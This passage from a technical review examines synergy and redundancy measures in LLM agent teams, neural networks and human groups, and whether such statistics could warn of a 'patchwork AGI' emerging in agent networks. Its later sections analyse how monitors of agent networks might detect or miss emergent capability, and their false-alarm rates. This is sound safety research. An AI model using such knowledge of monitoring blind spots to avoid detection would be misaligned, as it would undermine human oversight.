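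The interaction between redundancy and synergy could have a simpler explanation, which is that agents tend to repeat their guesses. This analysis uses MMI, which assigns 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy to two agents that ignore each other and always repeat their last guess category. With two categories per agent, no pair can have a higher product of redundancy and synergy. Agents that repeat their guesses could therefore produce the interaction without a shared goal or complementary roles. They could also help their group win, because the game rewards groups in which some members keep their guesses while others adjust. The regression controls for the difficulty of the hidden number but not for how often agents repeat their guesses.

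Riedl then used a mediation analysis to test whether the theory-of-mind prompt improves performance by increasing synergy. The estimated indirect effect was 0.034, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.07 (p = 0.053). Riedl calls this effect marginal in the main text but significant in the appendix. The method assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both early synergy and success, but persistence might affect both.

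A more direct test would fix some agents' guesses for a set number of rounds and compare these groups with groups whose agents are all free to respond. If the fixed groups scored as high on the product of synergy and redundancy and won as often, the scores and wins would no longer be evidence of coordination.

### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and reports using 100 groups per model and condition. Newer models have since replaced those four and GPT-4.1.

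| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, plain | 11% | 53% | 60% | 51% |
| Success, persona | 14% | 59% | 75% | 71% |
| Success, theory of mind | 5.5% | 61% | 71% | 58% |
| Practical criterion, pooled (p) | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.662 | 0.0002 |
| Emergence capacity, theory of mind (p) | 0.061 | 0.200 | 0.003 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Differentiated groups, plain | 86% | 68% | 64% | 89% |
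| Differentiated groups, theory of mind | 80% | 86% | 86% | 97% |

Personas coincided with higher success in all four models. The increases of 15 points for Gemini and 20 for Qwen3 are unlikely to be due to chance, given 100 groups per condition. Adding the theory-of-mind instruction to the personas lowered success in every model except Llama 70B, where success rose by 2 points. If the instruction creates a goal-directed collective, as Riedl argues, that collective was usually no better at the game than groups with personas alone.

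The emergence results also vary more between models than Riedl suggests on the project page. Riedl writes there that GPT-4.1, Llama 70B and Gemini all show strong emergence with the theory-of-mind prompt, but emergence capacity in that condition was not significant for Llama 70B. For Gemini, the practical criterion was not significant in the pooled test, although the rank test was strongly positive for both prompts with personas.

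Differentiation was common even in groups that rarely succeeded at the game. In the plain condition, 86% of Llama 8B groups had significantly different members, but only 11% succeeded. This is probably because each agent's prompt lists its own past guesses. A random difference in the first round changes what the agent sees in the second, so agents with identical instructions develop lasting differences. Such differences are therefore weak evidence that a group has divided up its work.

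Qwen3 agents often got stuck reasoning in circles. An agent might note that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, conclude that no whole number could be right, and reread the instructions, without considering that the others had changed their guesses. Some agents considered this but could not decide what to assume about the others. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". To stop the loops, he instructed agents to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves re-evaluating it more than once.

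That line may have affected the measurements, because it tells agents to be persistent and the measure counts persistence as synergy. Qwen3 had the strongest evidence of emergence capacity of the four models, with p-values of about 10⁻¹⁰ in all conditions, including the plain one. We can't know how much of this comes from the model and how much from the instruction without a version of the other experiments that includes the same line.

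### Agents that exchange messages

Agents in most real teams talk to one another, and their messages are harder to analyse. An experimenter can make the task easier by building the synergy into the evidence, so that the correct values are known in advance and don't have to be estimated from a short log.

Chu and Shen (2026) take this approach in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. In one example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which was delivered. This is another XOR case. If the agents exchange the connector types, they learn whether the two match. If they exchange only their estimates of the probability of a match, both report 50% and the team learns nothing.

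They define the cost of sharing opinions instead of observations as

Δ = I(Y; U | S, P),

where Y is the answer, U is everything the agents privately observed, S is what they all know, and P is the set of probabilities they would report if they reasoned perfectly. For the connectors, Δ is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats, which equals the synergy. In general, Δ is a conditional mutual information that requires no redundancy measure, so it avoids the dispute over how to define synergy.

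To test the formula, Chu and Shen gave each of two agents a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a two-bit code. The two bits were useful only together. They varied Δ over nine settings. For Qwen3.5-27B, the accuracy penalty for combining probabilities instead of raw facts differed from the predicted value by at most 0.020 nats. A smaller model deviated more because it made errors in estimating probabilities and in reading the combined facts. Among the experiments described here, this is the closest match between an information measure and the later performance of language-model agents, but it depends on the researchers having written the probabilities themselves.

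In another task, Chu and Shen keep the synergy constant while varying how the agents communicate. One agent has a table of yes-or-no decisions, half of them yes, and the other has a code that picks out one entry. Neither agent alone can do better than chance, but together they have the full bit of information needed to answer. When the agent with the table had to send its entries without knowing the code, within a limit of 64 tokens, the team answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When the other agent sent the code first, the team answered all 100 correctly. Groups using another model, Gemma, left the code out of the message in 32 of 50 exchanges and answered only 35 of 50 cases correctly. For tables of up to 64 entries, a compact encoding removed the advantage of sending the code first. A full table of 1,024 entries fitted into a 256-token message, but the agent reading it got 3 of 25 cases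 wrong until Chu and Shen allowed it more reasoning.

Success rates ranged from 70% to 100% for the same bit of synergy, depending on the model and on which agent spoke first. A measure calculated from the information the agents hold describes what the team could work out, but how much of that it does work out depends on the messages.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that agents are poor at passing on such evidence in a debate. He split the criteria for a decision among agents so that the correct choice depended on every criterion. The agents disclosed all ten private criteria in only 6% of items. They disclosed each criterion about 62% of the time, so the figure would have been 0.9% if the disclosures had been independent. One missing criterion was enough to leave the group with the wrong choice.

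### Measures for free conversation

Estimating the information in ordinary text requires assigning probabilities to messages. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses a language model to do this. The model calculates the probability of a speaker's next message twice, once with the full earlier conversation and once with another speaker's messages hidden. The average difference between the two log-probabilities, in bits per token, measures the hidden speaker's influence and is called semantic transfer entropy.

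In 300 human conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, the persuader's influence on the other person averaged 1.70 bits per token, while the other person's influence on the persuader averaged 0.05. Goodall and colleagues also created artificial conversations between flexible and rigid speakers. Flexible speakers influenced their partners slightly more than rigid speakers did (0.52 against 0.46 bits), whether the partner was flexible or rigid.

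Their method extends to partial information decomposition (PID). For 325 claims in student essays, each supported by two premises, they calculated how well the premises predicted the claim separately and together. With the MMI redundancy measure, redundancy averaged 0.63 bits per token and synergy averaged 0.32. MMI gives an upper bound on synergy, and the interaction information gives a lower bound. The interaction information averaged −0.34 bits and was positive in only 32% of cases, so synergy isn't guaranteed for most of the claims.

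The method could work better for agents than for people. The probabilities in these experiments come from an outside model, whose predictions may differ from the speakers' own. If an agent runs on a model whose weights are available, running that model on the same context gives the exact probability of every message the agent could have sent. Hiding another agent's message and recalculating would then be a real intervention on the agent's input. Goodall and colleagues have so far applied the decomposition only to essays and the influence measure only to two-party conversations.

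Other researchers track the content of discussions without estimating information in bits. In *Beyond Final Outcomes*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents discuss 40 short news cases under five sets of rules. A language model broke each statement into individual claims, matched claims across agents and scored the agents' attitudes towards them.

Informational unity, a measure of convergence, averages how well each claim by one agent matches the closest claim by another, in content and in attitude. Matches below a threshold count as zero. For example, if agent A makes four claims, agent B makes six, and three of A's perfectly match three of B's with no other matches above the threshold, the score is ¾ for A and ½ for B, which average to 0.625. On three sets of human discussions, the scores correlated with people's ratings or measured agreement at 0.64, 0.73 and 0.99,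 though the first set contained only ten topics.

Jiang and colleagues found that when rules had agents repeatedly pool their statements, the agents shared more claims but covered a narrower range of them. When agents instead passed written ideas from one to the next, they covered a wider range of claims but had less in common. Adding the specific constraints that established discussion methods place on participants produced more distinct claims and more claims that went beyond the news report, but fewer shared claims, and less of the earlier content survived.

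In PID terms, informational unity resembles redundancy, and claims made by only one agent resemble unique information. Synergy has no counterpart because the method compares claims one pair at a time. If an agent draws a conclusion that follows only from two other agents' claims taken together, the method records it as going beyond the news report, just as it would a claim the agent had made up.

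*Tracing Coordination Dynamics in Multi-Turn LLM Discussions* covers 7,500 simulated discussions, with over 125,000 messages, in which agents tried to agree on labels for text. Over the rounds, the messages became more alike in wording and meaning, and their numerical representations varied along fewer dimensions. Growing redundancy would produce this pattern, but so would any discussion approaching a finished answer.

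Nobody appears to have applied PID, O-information or integrated information to a team of language-model agents that exchange messages freely. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) recommends mutual information and transfer entropy for such groups. Besides the difficulties of representing text and estimating probabilities from it, the paper notes that long conversations among many agents would require a lot of computation. The table-and-code task would be a sensible place to start because its evidence contains exactly 1 bit of synergy, so researchers could check an estimator applied to the agents' messages against that value.

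## Whether synergy goes with competence

In Chu and Shen's table-and-code task, teams with the same synergy in their evidence succeeded at different rates, depending on how they communicated. That result doesn't show whether groups or networks with more synergy in their behaviour tend to be more competent. Three small cases show that synergy in behaviour and competence can each occur without the other.

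### Synergy without gain, and gain without synergy

Suppose two advisers answer a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely to be correct. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. One adviser's answer carries 0.119 bits of information about the truth. The two agree 58% of the time, and are then right in 84% of cases, which leaves 0.623 bits of uncertainty. When they disagree, the full bit remains. Together they therefore carry

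1 − (0.58 × 0.623 + 0.42 × 1) = 0.219 bits.

Minimum mutual information (MMI) sets the redundancy at 0.119 bits and counts the other 0.100 bits as synergy, although the advisers have never interacted. The Williams-Beer measure and the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues give the same synergy. Synergistic disclosure gives zero. It counts only what can be learned from a message that reveals nothing about either adviser's advice on its own. Such a message can reveal only whether the advisers agree, and agreement alone does not favour yes or no.

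A team with two advisers is also no more accurate than a team with one. If it follows them when they agree and tosses a coin when they don't, it is right 49% + 21% = 70% of the time. The second adviser only helps the team judge how far to trust the answer, which is useful if the team can abstain or vary its bets, but not if it must always say yes or no.

Suppose two agents each attach a random bit to their reports, and a script records whether the bits match. Under every measure, the two bits have 1 bit of synergy about the recorded value. No agent reads the record, so deleting the script would not change what the team can do. Restricting emergence to task-relevant outcomes, as Riedl and Rosas propose, excludes this case but not that of the advisers, because their target is the correct answer.

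In the third case, a team works out the tax due on Japanese invoices. One agent translates the invoice, another converts the amount at a fixed exchange rate, and a third applies the tax rules. No agent has the skills to do the whole job alone, but the team can do it. The last message states the tax due, so it carries all the information about the output, and the ceiling on synergy is therefore zero. The agents' skills don't affect the calculation because they are the same in every run, and a constant carries no information.

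If the exchange rate changed daily and only the second agent knew it, the result would depend on the choice of sources. An analyst would find synergy about the tax due when using the invoice amount and the rate as sources, but would still find none when using the agents' messages.

Synergy does imply that someone who watches the members one at a time will miss information that watching them together would reveal. It also means that some tasks require combining information from several agents. If the correct answer is the XOR of two facts held by different agents, a team cannot reliably succeed without combining them, but a high synergy value doesn't show that anyone has done so.

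### Behaviour and mechanism

The advisers illustrate a distinction from *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022), a reply to physicists who study group interactions. A high-order mechanism is a rule that links three or more elements at once and cannot be split into rules for pairs. High-order behaviour is a pattern in the resulting data that appears only when an observer considers several elements together. Synergy describes behaviour, and it need not come from a high-order mechanism.

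Their example has three magnetic spins, each of which tends to point the opposite way from the other two. There are only two directions, so at least two spins must point the same way. The same problem arises if three agents each choose one of two servers and every pair tries to avoid sharing. In the extreme case where the agents never all choose the same server, six of the eight possible arrangements remain, and they are equally likely by symmetry. The three choices together have an entropy of log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits, which is 0.415 bits less than three independent choices would have. Each pair has 0.082 bits of mutual information, so the three pairs account for 0.245 bits of the difference. The remaining 0.170 bits are the interaction information, and hence a lower bound on the synergy that any two agents have about the third, even though every rule in the system involves only two agents.

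Conversely, a rule involving three agents can produce a log with no synergy. Suppose agent C always reports the XOR of the bits it receives from A and B. If A happens to send 0 every time, C's report is a copy of B's bit, and the log contains no synergy. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) makes the general point that constraints on the states a system can take may reduce an apparently high-order rule to a lower-order one, and that distinct mechanisms can produce overlapping behaviour.

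Synergy can still be a clue to mechanism. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) reports that group mechanisms can produce synergy that low-order statistics cannot detect. However, the amount of synergy depends in a complex, non-linear way on the strength of group mechanisms relative to pairwise ones.

A team's competence depends on its mechanisms, which determine how it will handle a new task or the loss of a member. Synergy measured from a log describes how the team behaved on the inputs it received. To link the two, researchers have to intervene on a system or compare many systems whose competence they can measure. They have done this with artificial neural networks, and they have compared groups of people in observational studies.

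### Small networks that need to combine inputs

*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2022; final version in *PLOS Computational Biology*, 2024) starts with two tasks whose requirements are known. In COPY, a network must repeat the first of two input bits, and in XOR, it must combine them. Proca and colleagues trained each network, which had two hidden layers of ten neurons, on one of these tasks. For each neuron, they averaged its synergy with every other neuron in its layer. They then switched neurons off one after another, starting with either the most or the least synergistic, and recorded how performance fell.

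Removing synergistic neurons did more damage, especially in the XOR networks. Proca and colleagues also trained some networks with dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training, at rates of up to 50%. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks. COPY networks trained this way could lose more than half their neurons before performance suffered, even when the synergistic ones were removed first, but XOR networks remained sensitive to the loss of synergistic neurons.

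This is good evidence that synergy matters when the task requires integration. It is weaker evidence that synergistic neurons contribute more to competence in general, because a lesion measures how hard a neuron is to replace. If three neurons carry the same bit, removing one does no harm, even if the bit is essential. A silent neuron has no entropy, and so no synergy, and removing it also does no harm. A ranking by synergy therefore puts silent neurons and redundant neurons together at the low end.

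In further experiments, Proca and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D environment, where the types of barrier around an agent encoded the input bits and the agent had to move forwards or backwards to find a reward. They also trained networks on sets of tasks from cognitive neuroscience. They report that synergy increased as networks learned multiple diverse tasks, and suggest that a network can reuse the same neurons for several tasks by distinguishing the tasks through the neurons' joint activity. Such reuse would be efficient, but a team could also become versatile by assigning each task to a different specialist, which by Proca and colleagues' account relies on unique information rather than synergy.

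### Attention heads in language models

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to language models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most of them, the parts were attention heads, components that determine which earlier words a model draws on at each step. In the DeepSeek model, they were experts, sub-networks the model switches between. The models generated 100 tokens in response to each prompt. The prompts covered six categories, from grammar correction to imagining an underwater future for humanity.

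At every token, the researchers recorded the overall size of each head's output as a single number. They then applied integrated information decomposition to every pair of heads. They measured synergy as the part that is synergistic both before and after each step, and redundancy as the part that is redundant at both times. They ranked the heads by their average synergy with the others and again by redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other for each head.

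The middle layers were mostly synergistic, and the early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, a model whose developers saved copies throughout training, this pattern was absent at first and appeared gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it; learning is also needed.

Two interventions link the ranking to performance. Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. Adding random noise to the 25% most synergistic heads lowered accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, more than adding it to randomly chosen heads. Adding noise to redundant heads lowered accuracy the least.

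The third experiment tested whether training synergistic heads improves a model more than training other heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems, five times per condition, while updating only half of its heads: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. Under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half (Hedges' g about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). Under supervised training on worked solutions, the three conditions did not differ significantly.

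Hedges' g divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within each group. Here that spread is the variation between repeated runs of the same procedure, which can be small. A g of 5.0 therefore means that the two groups' results hardly overlapped, but the gain in accuracy may still have been small.

The reinforcement-learning result is harder to dismiss than the lesion results because it shows an improvement and not just damage. But all these comparisons confound synergy with depth. The synergistic heads are mainly in the middle layers, the redundant heads are near the input and output, and the random heads are spread throughout. If training the middle layers works better for some other reason, training the synergistic half would give better results even if synergy made no difference. Comparing high- and low-synergy heads within the same layer would separate the two explanations.

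The measure may also count persistence as synergy. Two heads whose output sizes drift slowly and independently over a passage could score as synergistic without combining any information. This problem affects both MMI, which Riedl and Rosas say the study used, and the Williams-Beer formula, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that output size is a simplification, since it discards the content of a head's output. They also left out the layers between the attention heads, which contain a large share of a model's parameters.

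The study compares parts within a single model. The ranks are relative and are rescaled from 0 to 1 in each model, so they cannot show whether more capable models have more synergy, which is the comparison that matters for groups of agents. Attention heads are also trained together to serve one output, unlike agents from different developers.

### Evolved reservoir computers

*Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (Tolle, Luppi and colleagues, 2026) compared whole systems. A reservoir computer is a network whose internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only the readout, the weights that turn the network's state into an output. Tolle and colleagues used networks of 100 nodes, connected according to a map of the human brain, and trained them to forecast six chaotic systems, including the Lorenz attractor, a simplified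 model of convection.

The macro signal was the forecast, and the parts were the nodes. A forecast counted as emergent if the practical criterion, Ψ, was above zero, and as successful if its error was below a fixed limit.

The researchers first evolved ten populations of 100 networks for 3,000 generations, keeping the settings that gave the lowest error. Ψ rose in every population as the error fell. They then evolved ten more populations for high Ψ, without selecting for accuracy, and the error fell as well. Next they evaluated 4,000 networks with random settings 100 times on each chaotic system. When a forecast was emergent, its median chance of success exceeded 80% in all six systems. In four of the six, forecasts that were not emergent usually failed.

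Some networks were exceptions, either succeeding without emergence or rarely succeeding despite strong emergence. The populations evolved for high Ψ also had brief periods of poor forecasting, which were most pronounced when Ψ rose above the level reached by the networks selected for accuracy.

This is the most direct evidence for a link between an emergence measure and the competence of a whole system, but part of the link follows from the choice of macro signal. The Lorenz system moves smoothly, so its present state is a good predictor of its state a moment later. The same is true of any accurate forecast of the system, which tends to raise Ψ. Tolle and colleagues found that Ψ had risen partly because the forecasts predicted themselves better, which follows directly from accuracy. It had also risen because single nodes predicted the forecasts worse, which does not follow directly from accuracy.

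To test whether smoothness could explain the result, they shuffled the readout weights of trained networks. Forecasts became much worse and Ψ fell sharply (g = 3.47 for networks selected for accuracy), so not every readout of these networks scores highly. But the forecast feeds back into the network as its next input, so shuffling the weights also changes the network's behaviour and may make the output less smooth. A stronger control would be a readout trained to produce a smooth signal that is useless for the forecast.

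Tolle and colleagues accept that they have not proved causation, because an unidentified property of the networks could raise both accuracy and Ψ. Nobody can adjust Ψ directly while holding everything else fixed. Selecting for emergence produced networks that did better on chaotic systems they had not evolved for, but only in some cases.

A reservoir computer has a readout that receives the state of every node at every step and is trained to extract useful information from their joint state. Most networks of agents have no equivalent. Each agent sees only a few messages, so useful information spread across the whole network may go unused, like the matching bits in the second constructed case.

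Luppi and Mediano worked on all three studies of neural networks, Rosas worked on two, and Rosas and Mediano developed the main measures. This overlap is common in a young field, but it makes replication by other researchers more valuable.

### Groups of people

*Integrated information as a metric for group interaction* (Engel and Malone, 2018) comes closest to testing a team. It uses data from 68 four-person groups that had worked together on varied tasks, such as thinking of uses for a brick, solving visual puzzles and copying text into a shared editor. Some groups talked face to face, and others used text chat. Each group's collective intelligence is a single number calculated from its task scores, based on a statistical factor that explained about 40% of the variation across tasks.

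Engel and Malone measured integrated information, φ, from who was speaking at each moment. For the face-to-face groups, software divided the recordings into 200-millisecond steps and marked each person as speaking or silent. The researchers measured prediction over a two-second delay, which gave the highest average φ. For the chat groups, each line of text was one step. The researchers compared the whole group with the two subgroups that depended on each other least, not with its individual members.

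Groups with higher φ tended to have higher collective intelligence (r = 0.370, p = 0.003), with φ accounting for about 14% of the variance in collective intelligence. Without one borderline outlier, the correlation fell to 0.290 and the share of variance to about 8%.

Engel and Malone found a similar association among the editors of 999 Wikipedia articles. Controlling for the number of editors and edits, groups that edited better articles had higher φ before the article reached its quality grade. They also found that φ in traffic between computers on the internet rose over six years, but they did not measure performance in that study.

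These correlations involve more than synergy, because φ also increases when information unique to one member moves to another, as when one person regularly speaks after another. φ doesn't depend on what anyone says, so two groups with the same pattern of speaking would have the same φ even if one solved the puzzle and the other talked about something unrelated. Engel and Malone note that simpler statistics might predict performance equally well, and suggest comparing φ with how evenly members take part. They also assumed, without testing, that the patterns of activity were stable over time.

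The larger literature on collective intelligence does not fill this gap. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work, the quality of a group's collaboration was about twice as important as individual skill in predicting it. But good collaboration could consist of sharing facts, dividing the work or catching mistakes, and only some of these involve synergy.

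The general factor is disputed. *g versus c*, a critical review of 19 samples, found that the factor's originators and their colleagues had reproduced it in every attempt, but that every attempt by unconnected researchers had partly or completely failed. It estimated the correlation between the factor and performance on separate test tasks at 0.26. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalyses the 22 studies and favours a model with three factors below the general one, named in its title as memory, attention and reasoning. If the general factor is unreliable, Engel and Malone's correlation with it is unreliable too.

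People in these groups also differ from AI agents in ways that affect the comparison. Each person brought different abilities and experiences, whereas agents in a team often run on the same model. A developer may also fix the agents' speaking order in advance, in which case the pattern of who speaks when would reflect that design rather than how well the agents work together.

### The reply that synergy needs redundancy

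Riedl and Rosas, who defend the synergy approach, argue that synergy improves a team's performance only when its members also have redundancy about a shared goal. In their account, a given number of parts can encode more information in synergistic combinations than in copies, but the failure of a single part can destroy that information. Redundancy protects against such failures but uses capacity less efficiently. Their main evidence from AI agents is the interaction that Riedl found in the guessing game, though persistent guessing could also explain it.

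Tolle and colleagues reach a similar view because their high-Ψ networks went through periods of poor forecasting. They conclude that the best performance requires a balance between synergy and redundancy, with considerably more synergy than randomly set networks have. The dropout experiments are consistent with this, since redundancy made those networks more robust.

The reply deals well with the matching bits, which carry no information about a shared goal, but it does not address the other two constructed cases. Under MMI, the two advisers have 0.119 bits of redundancy and 0.100 bits of synergy about the correct answer, yet the pair is right only 70% of the time. The tax team has no synergy in its messages, yet it succeeds at a job that none of its members can do. Having both redundancy and synergy is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a team to outperform its best member.

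The claim that competence requires a balance of synergy and redundancy is also hard to refute unless researchers state beforehand how much of each a particular task requires. Otherwise, a defender can blame a high-synergy group's failure on too little redundancy and a high-redundancy group's failure on too little synergy.

Riedl and Rosas use the term "synergistic depth" for the extent to which a correct answer depends on considering several informative factors jointly. Their example is a question that language models have got wrong: whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance alone suggests walking, but anyone who also considers the purpose of the trip will realise that the car has to be there. They predict that models will tend to fail on tasks with high synergistic depth, even if people find those tasks easy.

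If the conjecture holds for teams, the link between synergy and competence would depend on the task. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents three kinds of evidence: copies of the answer, separate halves of it, and two bits whose XOR is the answer. How much the agents combine their evidence should predict success on the XOR tasks, where neither bit is useful alone, and matter much less when the agents have copies of the answer. A synergy score that predicted success equally well on all three would more likely be measuring a general quality of the team, such as how reliably its members read and answer messages.

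## Whether these statistics could give early warning in a network of agents

A measure that tracks competence only loosely, and only on some tasks, could still give useful warning if it rose early enough. The people who most want such a measure worry about abilities that develop where nobody is testing for them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call the main version of this worry the patchwork AGI hypothesis. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and argue that it may first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually.

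In Tomašev and colleagues' example, an orchestrator produces a financial report by asking one agent to find market news and company filings, another to extract the key figures, and another to analyse trends by running code, then combining the results. Such networks make economic sense because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks, and shared protocols let agents find and use one another's skills. A network could gain general ability gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly if someone introduces an orchestrator that is better at dividing up tasks. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people may not recognise this at once, since standard evaluations test a single system. Kim and colleagues' teams showed no sign of such a transition and on average did no better than a single agent, but they were small and worked on fixed benchmarks.

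Tomašev and colleagues would detect a patchwork AGI by looking for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. They would have monitors track the hardest tasks that the best coalitions can complete, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and which agents communicate with which. Stable, high-bandwidth groups might act as "intelligence cores". They also suggest watching growth rates as well as thresholds, because there may be no clear moment when such a system arrives.

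These proposals rely on outcomes and network structure rather than on synergy. Testing outcomes is difficult in an open network because nobody can rerun every coalition, and it finds only the abilities that someone thought to test. A synergy measure could run in the background on ordinary records. Emergence capacity does not require a macro signal, so it might detect a form of coordination that no evaluator anticipated. But it could also miss the financial team entirely, as it would miss the tax team in the previous section, because the last message contains the whole result.

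### What an early indicator has to do

Research on neural networks has a term for this kind of early-warning indicator, "progress measure". *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) credits Barak and colleagues with introducing progress measures as metrics that improve smoothly and precede emergent behaviour. An indicator for a network of agents would have to meet four requirements.

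- It must rise before the ability does, by long enough for someone to act. If both rise together, testing the ability directly is better.
- False alarms must be rare enough, or cheap enough to investigate, that people keep responding to them.
- It must work on the data that a monitor can get, which will usually be incomplete.
- It must keep its meaning when agents join, leave or make copies of themselves.

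Riedl and Rosas rank claims about synergy in five levels: detection, localisation, causal identification, control and prediction. Early warning requires prediction, and most experiments on groups of language-model agents have attempted only detection. Riedl's early-round analyses come closest to prediction, but they concern whether a group will win the game it is already playing, not whether it is about to gain a new ability.

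### Precedents in physics and in training

The best-studied precedent is the Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. At high temperatures, random flips keep the grid disordered. Below a critical temperature, most spins point the same way. In 2013, Lionel Barnett and colleagues simulated this transition and measured global transfer entropy, which is the information that all the other spins give about a spin's next state beyond what its own present state gives:

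G = average over spins i of I(Xᵢ′; all other spins | Xᵢ).

G was highest while the grid was still disordered, so a slowly cooling grid passes the peak before it becomes ordered. Mutual information between pairs of spins peaked only at the transition.

*Synergy as a warning sign of transitions* (Marinazzo, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) found that synergy gives the same advance signal. The researchers simulated a 512 × 512 grid of spins 1,000 times at each of 50 temperatures, and decomposed the information that two neighbours give about a spin. Synergy peaked in the disordered phase and redundancy at the transition. The synergy peak was much more pronounced when the target was the spin's next state rather than its present one. Minimum mutual information (MMI) and the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues gave identical results, which is unusual and makes the finding more convincing.

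A small example shows why synergy can peak first. Suppose an agent chooses between two plans after looking at what two neighbours chose. If they agree, it usually follows them, and if they disagree, it picks a plan at random. Over time, the neighbours agree more often and the agent follows them more reliably.

| Stage | Neighbours agree | Agent follows them when they agree | Redundancy (bits) | Synergy (bits) |
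|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 70% | 90% | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Late | 98% | 99% | 0.86 | 0.04 |

Synergy is highest between the early and late stages, when the neighbours influence the agent but still differ from each other. In the early stage, the agent hardly responds to its neighbours, so there is little information of any kind. In the late stage, the neighbours nearly always agree, so seeing the second one adds little to seeing the first.

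Other simulations support the early peak only in part. Deng, Wu and Guo (2014), in *Rényi Information flow in the Ising model with single-spin dynamics*, found it under two rules for flipping spins, using a generalised form of transfer entropy. With their measure, even the information flowing between pairs of spins peaked early, so a monitor might not need a synergy measure to get the warning. *Information Flow in First-Order Potts Model Phase Transition* (2018) covers spins with more than two possible states, which can become ordered abruptly. The peak again came before the transition, but the gap between them closed as the transition became more abrupt, which is when people would most need a warning.

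Global transfer entropy gave no early warning in simulated flocks. *Information flow in finite flocks* (Brown and Bossomaier, 2018) modelled animals that align with their neighbours, subject to some noise. Over long observation times, global transfer entropy did not peak before the flock ordered, and it stayed almost constant as the noise fell further. Over shorter times, it peaked at the transition rather than before it. A flock resembles a network of agents more closely than a grid does, because its members keep changing neighbours.

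Even where the early peak exists, it precedes a transition to conformity. In the 2014 talk *Information flow and phase transitions*, Barnett's examples of transitions worth predicting included market crashes caused by herding and seizures caused by runaway synchronisation. His answer to whether information flow could predict them was "Perhaps", and he called the Ising result a proof of concept. A similar signal might warn that thousands of trading agents are about to adopt the same strategy, which would be useful, but it would not show that they are about to do something none of them can do alone.

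A monitor would also have trouble recognising a peak in time to give a warning. The physicists knew the temperature of every grid and could average many runs. Someone watching a single network would see a value rise, but could identify the peak only after the value had started to fall.

The other precedent does involve competence. Neural networks sometimes memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly start to answer new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) studied this in small networks that learned addition modulo 97, where 96 + 3 equals 2. The researchers sorted the 250 neurons of the hidden layer into ten clusters and calculated the O-information of every combination of clusters. They used the most negative value as the measure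 of the network's synergy.

Networks that later grokked had a small peak in synergy early in training. Networks that never grokked, because the penalty on large weights was too strong, had lower synergy. Clauw and colleagues also trained the most synergistic part of a network by itself. In one setting, this part grokked sooner than the whole network, although the difference between it and the remaining neurons was not large.

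This is the closest existing analogue to an early warning of ability, but it rests on one task and five random starts per setting, and Clauw and colleagues say that the hypothesis needs to be checked with more models and statistical tests. When the penalty on large weights was weak, synergy rose, fell and rose again before the network generalised, so anyone acting on the first peak would have acted too soon. The network's error on new examples also peaked during the first rise, so an ordinary test might have given a similar warning with much less computation.

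Riedl and Rosas cite these results as partial support for a broader conjecture that grokking is a switch from redundancy to synergy. They predict that the switch coincides with the jump in generalisation. If so, the switch would help explain grokking but would come too late to warn of it.

Applying the same search to agents would also require a lot of data. Ten clusters form 968 combinations of three or more, and Clauw and colleagues estimated each combination's value from thousands of arithmetic problems. With only a short log of agent activity, the most extreme of the 968 estimates would look synergistic by chance, even if the agents ignored one another.

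### What a good test would still get wrong

Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 networks are becoming dangerously capable, and a test flags 90% of those networks (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity). The test would catch 9 of the 10 dangerous networks, but it would also flag about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 1.8% of its alarms would be correct.

| Test | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
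|---|---|---|---|
| 95% specificity | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 99.9% specificity | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Two independent tests, each with 95% specificity | 8 | 25 | 24% |
| Test that flags 32% of harmless networks | 9 | 3,197 | 0.3% |

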